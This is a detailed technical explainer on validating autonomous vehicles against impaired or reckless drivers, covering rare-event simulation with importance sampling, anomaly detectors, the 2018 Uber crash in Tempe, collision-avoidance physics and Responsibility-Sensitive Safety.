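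Sarkar and Czarnecki extend this to continuous choices of speed and distance, with separate values of λ for the gap, the time to collision and the driver's progress. The signs of the three values give eight types of driver. For example, a driver with a positive value for progress and negative values for the gap and time to collision cuts in fast and close.

The researchers fitted the model to 80 percent of 74,449 cut-ins recorded in Michigan and compared its output with the rest. Matching the two distributions point by point gave correlations of 0.92 for time to collision and 0.98 for the gap. The model fits ordinary cut-ins well, but these make up nearly all the data, so a high correlation is weak evidence that it also reproduces the few that almost end in a crash.

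The model also suits an impatient driver better than a sleeping one. Sarkar and Czarnecki don't model alcohol or fatigue. Their simulated driver chooses a speed and a gap for each cut-in. Choosing the gap at random doesn't reproduce the behavior of a sleeping driver, who makes no choices and might go five seconds without steering.

### The curse of rarity and importance sampling

Even with a realistic driver model, a simulation of ordinary traffic will spend nearly all its computing time on uneventful driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity because the events that matter are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them.

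If an event has probability p per encounter, the number of simulated encounters needed to estimate p with a relative error r is

N = (1 − p) / (p·r²).

Here the relative error is the standard error divided by p. If one encounter in a million ends in a collision and the tester accepts a 10 percent relative error, N is about 100 million. Requiring 95 percent confidence that the estimate is within 10 percent of p would nearly quadruple N.

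Importance sampling reduces this number by making the event more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The tester gives simulated drivers more lapses, for instance, so that one encounter in 100 ends in a collision. Since the event is now 10,000 times too common, each collision counts as only 0.0001 of one. In general, a run x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a collision, divided by the number of runs. With 9,900 runs, the tester would expect 99 collisions, and 99 × 0.0001 / 9,900 gives back one in a million. If every collision has the same weight, the formula for N still works with 0.01 in place of p, so 9,900 runs give the same 10 percent error as 100 million ordinary ones.

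An ideal simulation would contain only collisions, in the proportions in which they occur on the road. One run would then be enough, but setting it up requires already knowing the collision rate it is meant to estimate. Sarkar and Czarnecki approximate this ideal by searching their eight driver types for the driver most likely to cause a near-crash, which they define as a gap of 1 cm or less while the automated car is still moving. Near-crashes occurred in about 0.056 percent of ordinary runs and in 3 to 4 percent of runs with drivers chosen by this search or by a standard alternative, the cross-entropy method. Probably more important, the weights varied 99 percent less with their search than with the cross-entropy method.

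They also claim a speed-up on the order of 10,000 times over plain simulation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. At those near-crash rates, even perfectly equal weights would reduce the number of runs by a factor of 76 at most. The paper also says its method produced near-crashes more often than the standard one, but the averages in the text show the opposite, perhaps because someone swapped them.

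Importance sampling gets harder as scenes get longer and busier. Each run's weight is the product of several factors, one for each decision the tester has altered. If each factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is about 9 after ten decisions and about 5 billion after 100. A few runs then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few road users.

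### Dense reinforcement learning and TeraSim

One way out is to let traffic behave normally most of the time and alter only the few decisions that could cause a conflict. A neural network could learn which decisions those are, but the curse of rarity affects learning too. Such a network learns by averaging small corrections, one from each training sample. In Liu and Feng's analysis, the corrections from uneventful driving average out to nothing, but they still vary and so add noise. If a fraction ρ of the samples is safety-critical,

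variance using all samples ≥ (variance using only critical samples) / ρ.

When ρ is one in a million, the uneventful samples make the variance at least a million times larger and contribute nothing to the average. This assumes that corrections vary about as much in uneventful samples as in critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. They also warn against keeping only the crashes, because the network needs near misses to learn how they differ from crashes, and because the quiet minutes before a crash can be as uninformative as any other driving.

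In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues put this into practice with dense reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. They removed the uneventful moments from the training record, joined up the critical ones and trained the network on the result. The network then controlled when a surrounding car did something dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

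The group at the University of Michigan has since built TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator for safety testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, on whole trips through simulated city traffic. They first modelled ordinary traffic from recorded data, then made dangerous events more frequent and used importance sampling to correct for this. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with their figure of once every 330,000 miles for an average human driver.

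Autoware crashed so often that a tester could collect 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of plain simulation, so testing it hardly required the faster method. For a system as safe as an average human, the same 100 crashes would take 33 million miles, and the faster method would help a great deal. A system that crashes often is still useful for testing the method, because plain simulation can check the accelerated estimate with little computing.

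Simulating whole trips also exposed a fault that no dangerous driver had caused. Autoware stopped unexpectedly and failed to get through certain roundabouts. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. A tester who simulated only drunk drivers would probably have missed it.

### Generating the whole scene

A robotaxi's sensors also have to detect the drunk driver's car. Testing this in simulation requires artificial sensor data, which developers have begun to produce with generative world models. These are neural networks that generate a scene and continue it in response to the vehicle's actions.

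In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced such a model in *The Waymo World Model*. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 by training it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and ordinary videos don't contain these measurements.

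Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the robotaxi drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users, or describe a change, such as fog or nightfall, in words. The model can also turn dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

In one demonstration, a robotaxi evades a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction. The simulation follows a real event at first and then switches to generated images. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the robotaxi strays too far from its original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. Waymo's model generates the missing views. Other demonstrations show a reckless driver leaving the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

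The announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated data match real sensor data, or on whether the software makes the same mistakes with both. Waymo describes the scenes as hyper-realistic and uses videos to illustrate this, but a video can look convincing even when the timing of a swerve is wrong. For this test, a half-second error in timing matters more than an error in the texture of the road. Like the 13,000 scenarios in Waymo's earlier test set, the generated scenes also lack data on how often such situations occur, so they can reveal failures but can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

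### Checking the simulation

A program rewarded for causing crashes may learn to behave like no human driver. It might steer at the robotaxi and follow it when it swerves, whereas a drunk driver who has drifted over the line usually has no target. A tester can check for this by moving the robotaxi and running the scene again. If the driver is supposed to be asleep, the car's path should stay the same until the driver wakes. A tester can also compare simulated behaviour with data held back from the fitting, as Sarkar and Czarnecki did, but should examine the most dangerous few percent separately. Wandering and lapses should stay within the range that experiments support.

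Some simulated drivers behave plausibly but leave the robotaxi no way to avoid a crash. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from a separate test built from individual scenarios. For each cut-in, they calculated how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake, and labelled the case infeasible if that was harder than any human had braked in recorded cut-ins. They chose test cases from the rest, with more from the risky end. This keeps impossible cases from counting against the software, but it also removes some crashes that really happen, which an estimate of the crash rate has to include.

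Wrong weights are harder to notice, because the simulation can look perfectly realistic. In the earlier example, 99 collisions with a weight of 0.0001 each gave an estimate of one in a million. One more collision with a weight of 0.01 would double it. Testers can detect this kind of dependence by calculating the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted collisions that would be as informative. It is 99 before the extra collision and about 4 after it. The tester should then alter the simulation so that collisions of that kind occur more often, and run it again.

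A large effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is right. If the altered simulation never produces a driver who falls asleep, the estimate leaves out the collisions such drivers cause, and the weights can't be used to detect the omission. The assumed frequencies of these events in real traffic may also be wrong. If drivers fall asleep ten times as often as the tester assumed, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low, however many simulations are run. Testers can look for such errors by using plain simulation to estimate how often a more common event occurs, such as hard braking, and comparing the result with both the weighted estimate and road data. When a frequency is poorly known, they should report the crash rate under several assumptions about it.

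Simulated sensor data can be too clean, with no headlight glare, dirty lenses or spray from the road. The robotaxi then detects a drifting car earlier than it would in reality. Two cars approaching each other at 30 mph close the distance at about 27 metres per second, so detecting the other car 15 metres too early gives the software more than half a second extra. To measure how much earlier detection happens in simulation, a developer can recreate a recorded drive, run the same perception software on the recording and the simulation, and compare when it first detects each road user. The comparison should include drives at night and in rain.

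Scenes made from dashcam footage need another check because their lidar data are generated, not recorded. The developer can take drives for which a Waymo recorded both camera images and lidar data, generate new lidar data from the camera images alone, and compare them with the recorded lidar data.

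## Recognising an unusual situation while driving

An automated driving system can encounter three kinds of unusual situation. An object or image may be unfamiliar, such as a fallen tree or a camera view full of spray. A familiar road user may move abnormally, as drunk drivers do. Or everything in the scene may be familiar, but in a combination that changes what the car should do, as when a road worker is holding a stop sign. Each kind needs its own detector, because a detector built for one can miss the others. For example, a camera network that recognises cars perfectly will correctly label a drunk driver's car as a car, but it won't detect that the car is moving abnormally.

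### Unfamiliar objects and images

The simplest detector uses the uncertainty of the network that classifies objects. The network gives every class it knows a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class) = exp(score) / Σ exp(score of each class).

If the result is 40 percent pedestrian, 35 percent cyclist and 25 percent car, the software can treat the object as unfamiliar. But the probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even when the object belongs to none of the classes. If a fallen tree scores 6 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist, the network classifies it as a car with 98 percent probability.

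Another approach measures distance from the training data. Before it classifies an image, a network turns it into a list of numbers, called features. The developer records the features of the training images and checks how far a new image lies from them. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is

d² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is a feature of the new image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that feature's average and standard deviation in training. In Koopman's chart of dry and wet roads, though, the average of all the training data lies in the empty gap between the two clusters. A damp road would then get the most normal score possible. Developers can avoid this by fitting a separate bell curve to each cluster, which statisticians call a Gaussian mixture model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a monitor that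 uses such a model to represent the healthy operation of a robot.

Developers can also detect unusual situations by training several networks from different random starting weights and checking whether their outputs differ. Training makes the outputs match on familiar images, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones. The networks may still make the same mistake, because they learned from the same data. Comparing different sensors is less prone to this problem. For example, brake lights on a video billboard can look like a car to a camera, while lidar measures a flat panel beside the road.

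Not every unfamiliar image is a danger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* that an error in perception doesn't necessarily affect how the whole system drives. For example, a car that mistakes a fallen tree for a parked van may still stop in time.

Researchers usually report two measures for these detectors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The other measure is the share of normal cases that trigger a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of anomalies. This is more useful to a tester because a car has to run at one threshold. If the scores of anomalies and normal cases follow bell curves of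 equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 still raises false alarms on about 25 percent of normal cases when it catches 95 percent of anomalies.

A high score can also come from a badly chosen test. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones and got an AUROC of almost exactly 1. But the clean and damaged roads came from different image collections, taken with different cameras in different places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart. Testers should therefore check that normal and anomalous images come from the same cameras and streets.

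### Road users who move abnormally

Automated driving software already predicts where other road users will go, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. An abnormal-motion detector compares these predictions with what happens next. One common measure is surprise,

surprise = −ln P(observed path).

If the software gives a car a 30 percent chance of turning left and the car turns left, the surprise is 1.2. If the software gives the car a one in 1,000 chance of mounting the pavement and it does so, the surprise is 6.9. Measuring the car's distance from the average prediction would work badly here, because the average of going straight and turning left is a path that hardly any driver takes.

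For a car that is simply keeping to its lane, distance is good enough. The software predicts the car's sideways position a second ahead, measures the error e when that second has passed, and divides it by the standard deviation σ it expected. It then adds up the squares:

S = Σ (e/σ)².

Suppose σ is 20 cm and a weaving car misses its predicted position by 40 cm every second, on alternating sides.

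| Seconds observed | S | Chance that a normal driver would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 12 | about 1 in 135 |
| 6 | 24 | about 1 in 1,900 |

Six errors in a row are unusual even if each one is ordinary. The calculation overstates the evidence, however, because it assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Readings a tenth of a second apart are mostly repeats of each other, and sober drivers also swerve around potholes, so large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. The software should also give less weight to old evidence, so that a car that swerved once soon counts as normal again. It can do this by subtracting a fixed amount from the total every second, stopping at zero.

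Unstable speed can also be evidence of an unusual situation. Le and colleagues measured each change in speed as a fraction of the higher speed, so slowing from 200 to 180 km/h scores 0.1, while slowing from 30 to 10 km/h scores 0.67. They calculated this for the recording car, but an autonomous vehicle could do the same for a car it is following.

Time is the main limitation. If the robotaxi and an oncoming car are both travelling at 30 mph, observing the car for six seconds requires a clear view of 160 metres, and the two meet as the six seconds end. Accumulating evidence works much better for a car ahead in the same direction, which the robotaxi may follow for minutes. For an oncoming car, predicting whether it is about to cross the line is more useful than assessing its driver.

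Mild impairment is also very hard to detect from a car's motion. In Jongen and colleagues' highway study, alcohol increased drivers' side-to-side wandering by only 2.5 cm. If drivers' sideways positions follow bell curves, it would take about 300 independent readings to raise the odds that a driver had been drinking by a factor of 100, or five minutes at one reading per second. Differences between sober drivers make detection even harder. Motion can reveal a driver who is weaving badly, but most people who have had a few drinks will appear normal.

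### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Evidence from motion can build up only if the software keeps it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

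| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
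| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. Once a classification had lasted a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. She was walking across the road, a simple path that a tracker could probably have predicted if it had kept her positions when her classification changed.

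The software switched its label for the object between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle within three seconds, a sign that it could not reliably identify what it was tracking. A detector that counted these changes could have raised an alarm while there was still time to slow down.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless violent manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres during the delay. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

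Other protections failed too. The operator was looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB thought that drug use might have impaired Herzberg's judgement, so the crash may have involved an impaired pedestrian.

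Uber later changed the software to keep an object's motion history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled another unusual situation.

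### Familiar things in a new combination

A stop sign printed on a billboard looks exactly like a real one, and both are stationary, so the software has to interpret the scene to recognise that the car should drive on. Researchers have tried to do this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models are trained on a vast range of pictures, so they may interpret the billboard correctly even if no driving log contains one.

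Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether more than 30 vision-language models could recognise unusual road scenes in real photographs. They began with 100 photographs, half showing anomalies, and asked whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-5 caught 77 percent of the anomalies but took 28.7 seconds per query, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 385 metres. Next, they asked models to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before deciding. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90 percent of the anomalies, up from 62 percent, but needed five queries per image.

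To reduce the delay, the researchers trained a small open model to answer immediately. It caught 91 percent of anomalies in a balanced test of 1,020 photographs and took 0.08 seconds to answer, in which time the car would travel about one metre. This is the most promising of these results, but the training and test photographs came from the same collection, and Gemini drafted the labels, which people then corrected. The model may do worse on scenes that differ more from its training data.

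Photographs also lack motion. Runwal and colleagues ran a model on five-second windows of video from practice clips for the British driving theory test. It took about half a second per window and detected 51 of 66 hazards, but raised false alarms on 84 of 180 normal windows. At that rate, checking a new window every two seconds would produce about 14 false alarms a minute in ordinary driving.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the car's action suits the scene. Their model receives part of a clip, ending before the decisive moment, and selects whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this choice with a description of what the car did. If a car stops for the stop sign on the billboard, the model should have selected "continue", and the mismatch counts as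 an anomaly.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the two-step method caught 77 percent of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54 percent when the same model simply judged the video, but false alarms rose from 7 to 12 percent of normal clips. In a variant of the test, the model caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use, though these are more dangerous.

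| Model and study | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases falsely flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Brusnicki and colleagues | 100 photographs | 77% | about 10% | 28.7 s |
| Small trained model, Brusnicki and colleagues | 1,020 photographs | 91% | about 3% | 0.08 s |
| Video model, Runwal and colleagues | 246 video windows | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s |
| Two-step method, Adejumo and colleagues | 235 generated clips | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s in the variant test |

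The false-alarm rates for Brusnicki and colleagues are calculated from their published precision and recall. The four tests use different material, so their results can't be used to rank the models. The two-step method's 47-second delay makes it too slow to warn a moving car, but a developer could use it to search driving logs overnight.

Adejumo and colleagues also found that a model trained on some versions of a scenario was right 94 percent of the time on other versions of the same scenario, but only about 73 percent of the time on groups of scenes it had not trained on. This is a reason to distrust high scores from trained models. Tests of a detector for atypical events should keep whole kinds of event out of the training data, because the detector is meant to recognise new kinds.

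### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one nearby car in 10,000 has a dangerously impaired driver. A detector catches 95 percent of these drivers and falsely flags 1 percent of the others. The chance that an alarm is right is

P(impaired | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094,

or just under 1 percent. Among 10,000 cars, the detector will probably catch the one impaired driver, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 9,999. A robotaxi that meets 300 cars in an evening would get three false alarms a night and one correct alarm every five weeks.

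This detector is far better than most of those above. If its scores followed a bell curve, its AUROC would be about 0.998. The same arithmetic applies to the small model of Brusnicki and colleagues. In a test where half the photographs were anomalous, 97 percent of its alarms were correct. If only one scene in 1,000 were anomalous, about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The software can make an alarm more informative by waiting for more evidence. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the car, the chance that its driver is impaired rises to about 47 percent. Weaving and unstable speed are not fully independent, though, since a rough road can cause both. The software can also take account of the time and place. If one driver in 500 is dangerously impaired on a street of bars at closing time, about 16 percent of single alarms there will be correct.

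With the original numbers, every correct alarm comes with about 105 false ones. A response is therefore worth triggering only if the benefit of one correct response outweighs the combined harm of 105 unnecessary ones. The car can ease off the accelerator, leave a larger gap, postpone an overtake, move slightly to the far side of the lane, or wait briefly at a green light while a suspicious car approaches from the side. These responses delay the passengers by a second or two and make the ride slightly less comfortable. The software can also save the recording for engineers and widen the range of paths it predicts for the flagged car, with almost no effect on the passengers.

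Hard braking, swerving out of the lane and stopping in traffic fail this test. Each can cause a crash, and repeating it 105 times to catch one drunk driver would probably do more harm than good. The car should respond in these ways only when it predicts a collision, whatever the other driver's state. A request for remote assistance is an intermediate case. It endangers nobody directly, but a large fleet making three needless requests per car every night would occupy many assistants.

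Uber's designers faced the same problem and made the car wait one second before responding. The delay reduces false alarms, but it does the most harm in the rare case when the alarm is real. The car could instead start slowing gently at once and brake harder as the evidence accumulates. It would then already be slowing if the danger was real, and a false alarm would cause little disruption.

### When no alarm sounds

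Missed detections are harder to notice than false alarms, which at least leave a record. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it has not trained on, so a robotaxi may fail to request help when it needs it. He considers this problem far from solved. The fallen tree that a network labels a car with 98 percent probability would pass any check based on that probability.

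When Runwal and colleagues compressed their video model to make it faster, the compressed version missed 59 of 66 hazards. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the versions they tested, 69 percent compared with 60 percent for the uncompressed one, because most of the video windows were normal and a model that rarely raises an alarm is usually right about those. Passengers would probably also prefer a model that raises fewer alarms. The same kind of compression had worked well on still photographs, so a developer who tested only on photographs would have missed the problem.

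A monitor gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If both were trained on data without flooded roads, both may treat floodwater as wet asphalt. At least one check should therefore not depend on the driving network's labels or confidence. For example, lidar can detect a solid object in the lane without classifying it. Such a check would not help when an officer is holding back traffic on an open road, because nothing solid blocks the lane.

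Testers can measure how often a system fails to raise an alarm only by using events they already know about. They can replay recorded and simulated atypical events, count those that raise no alarm, and report the result separately for each kind of event. A combined figure can hide a serious weakness, as the split between needless reactions and missed hazards showed. The tests should also record when each alarm came. Most published scores count an alarm half a second before impact as a detection, but it leaves a car travelling at 30 mph less than seven metres to respond.

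## Avoiding a collision that another driver causes

When its software flags a weaving car or predicts that someone will run a red light, a robotaxi can keep more distance, slow early, change lane, brake hard or swerve. The later it responds, the fewer of these options remain. The table estimates the downside of each option if the alarm is false, for a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph).

| Response | Warning needed | Cost if the alarm is false |
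|---|---|---|
| Keep more distance | Many seconds | Widening the gap from two seconds to three delays passengers by one second, and another car may move into the gap |
| Slow early | Several seconds | Ten seconds at 18 m/s delays passengers by one second |
| Change lane | Several seconds and a free lane | Almost nothing, unless the software has missed a motorcycle in the other lane |
| Brake hard | Two or three seconds | A driver 20 m behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, hits the robotaxi at a relative speed of about 10 m/s |
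| Swerve | One or two seconds | The robotaxi may hit a kerb, a cyclist or another car in space it had little time to check |

Being hit from behind is a common kind of crash for these cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists 18 real contacts in about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, most of them driven in 2019. In 14 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Eight of those Waymos were stopped, four were moving more slowly than the vehicle behind, and two were slowing down. The figures are old and don't show that any of the braking was needless, but they are a reason for an autonomous car to check the space behind it before braking hard.

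### Braking for a car that runs a red light

Suppose a car is about to run a red light and cross the robotaxi's path 45 metres ahead. The robotaxi is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, t its response time and b its braking. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10 metres before braking and 28.6 metres while braking, so it stops after 38.6 metres with about six metres to spare. With a response time of 1.2 seconds, it covers 24 metres before it starts to brake. Only 21 metres remain, and it reaches the conflict point at √(20² − 2·7·21), or about 10 m/s (23 mph).

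The robotaxi must respond within about 0.8 seconds to stop in time. If it had already slowed to 18 m/s because the other car looked suspicious, it could respond after 1.2 seconds and still stop about 25 centimetres short. This 10 percent reduction in speed delays the passengers by about a second and has the same effect here as responding 0.4 seconds sooner.

The robotaxi can avoid a collision without stopping if the two cars don't reach the same place at the same time. Without braking, it would get there after 2.25 seconds. Braking after 1.2 seconds delays its arrival by about a third of a second, during which a car crossing at 15 m/s moves another five metres, roughly its own length. That delay can prevent a collision, but it can also cause one if the robotaxi would otherwise have cleared the intersection first. The software therefore has to predict when both cars will arrive before it applies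 the brakes.

### Steering away from an oncoming car

Now suppose an oncoming car has drifted into the robotaxi's lane. It is 80 metres away and the two are closing at 40 m/s, so they will meet in two seconds. If the robotaxi can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it moves

y = ½ · 4 · (2 − t)²

metres to the side before they meet. A response time of 0.5 seconds allows 4.5 metres of sideways movement, while 1.2 seconds allows only about 1.3 metres. Two cars that meet squarely need about two metres to miss each other, so the robotaxi has to respond within about one second.

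These figures are optimistic. After moving 4.5 metres, the robotaxi is still travelling sideways at 6 m/s, and few streets have that much room. If it also has to stop moving sideways by the time the cars meet, the distances halve to about 2.3 metres with the faster response, which is just enough, and 0.6 metres with the slower one. Moving away from the centre line works whether or not a drowsy driver wakes, but swerving across it could put the robotaxi in front of the other car, because a driver who wakes will probably steer back towards their own lane.

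Braking alone can't prevent this collision. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second, they still collide, at a closing speed of about 28 m/s instead of 40. That halves the energy of the crash, which could save lives, but even a stopped robotaxi would be in the way. Braking also can't prevent a collision with a car approaching too fast from behind, or with one about to hit the side of a robotaxi that is already in an intersection. The Waymo in Atlanta had slowed to a stop when the speeding car hit it.

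The models of a competent driver in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, can't handle such conflicts either, because they avoid collisions only by braking. Wang and colleagues argue that reference models should steer as well. A car can brake and steer at once, but its tyres have limited total grip. If that grip is 8 m/s², braking at 7 m/s² leaves √(8² − 7²), or just under 4 m/s², for steering. On a slippery road with half the grip, steering at 4 m/s² would leave nothing for braking.

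### Rules based on reasonable behaviour

Because late responses are so limited, it helps to leave enough room beforehand. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed formulas for how much room is enough. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. The researchers developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

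For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes a bad but plausible sequence. The front car brakes at its assumed maximum, b_max, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until its driver responds, and then brakes at b_min or harder. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and values for a, b_min and b_max of 2, 5 and 7 m/s², two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of about 26 metres.

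If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the formula leaves just enough room for the required braking to work. After the braking, the cars are back in a safe position, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. A similar rule covers sideways distance, and if all drivers on a multi-lane road follow both rules, no collisions occur.

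When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of what both need to stop:

d = ρ·(v₁ + u₁)/2 + u₁²/(2·b₁) + ρ·(v₂ + u₂)/2 + u₂²/(2·b₂).

Each u is a car's speed after accelerating during the response time. RSS assumes that the car on the wrong side brakes harder, so b₂ is larger than b₁. If b₂ is 5 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and the other values stay the same, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need about 120 metres between them. At 80 metres, both should already be responding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that verifies RSS with formal proofs, also treats avoiding the collision as a shared responsibility of the two cars.

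The formula assumes that the other driver will brake, but a sleeping driver may never do so. In that case, no distance meets the formula's definition of safe, because the car will eventually hit even a stopped robotaxi. More distance only gives the robotaxi more time to move aside. Other impaired drivers break other assumptions. A drunk driver who runs a red light takes someone else's right of way, and one who drifts out of lane keeps moving sideways when the rules require them to stop.

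Another RSS rule requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing a different one. If the other car fails to respond properly, the robotaxi must look for a way to brake or steer clear while still meeting its obligations to other road users. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, when there may be no way to avoid a collision. The calculation also assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration, which is a good prediction if its driver is asleep but a bad one if the driver has just woken and jerked the wheel.

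### How much bad driving to expect

Whether RSS is cautious enough depends on the values used in its formulas. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard other road users may brake or accelerate, but does not set the values. According to Wang and colleagues, developers derive foreseeable ranges from recorded traffic, with limits that depend on how often a situation arises and how much risk people accept. The most dangerous behaviour of drunk and sleeping drivers is likely to fall outside these limits because it is rare in the recordings. Such drivers are foreseeable in another sense, since thousands of people die every year in crashes involving them.

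Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that guarding against everything other drivers might do would make driving impossible. If the robotaxi assumed that the car ahead could brake infinitely hard, it would be treating every moving car as if it were standing still. The last term of the following formula would vanish, and the gap in the example would grow from 26 to 54 metres. On a busy highway, the robotaxi cannot rule out a crash when cars surround it on all sides, and it can avoid being surrounded only by staying parked. They also argue that excessive caution would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and that regulators should set the values.

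This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants protection from every possible act by every driver, but less so for a particular car that has been weaving for ten seconds, because the robotaxi then has evidence that the usual assumptions don't apply. RSS already allows different values for human drivers, robotic cars and icy roads. A developer could also assume a longer response time and more sideways movement for a car flagged by the software. The extra room has little downside even when the flag is wrong, but it wouldn't help against a driver who looks normal until they run a red light, so the robotaxi would still need to respond quickly.

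### Planners that learn and planners that explain

Many developers now use end-to-end planners, neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. These networks usually learn by imitating recorded drives. Developers don't have to write down assumptions about other drivers, but they also can't use a formula to prove that the car will keep a safe distance. The networks also learn little about events that rarely appear in the recordings.

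Some newer planners write out their reasoning before they act. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that takes images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then plans about six seconds of driving. At a stop sign, it wrote that it was yielding to a black SUV and a white pickup truck already in the intersection. Nvidia first trained it on 700,000 video segments with labels that linked each driving decision to visible causes. It then rewarded the model for sound explanations, for paths that matched them, and for smooth paths that avoided collisions and stayed close to a human driver's. The reward for matching was needed because a model trained only by imitation can explain one action and carry out another.

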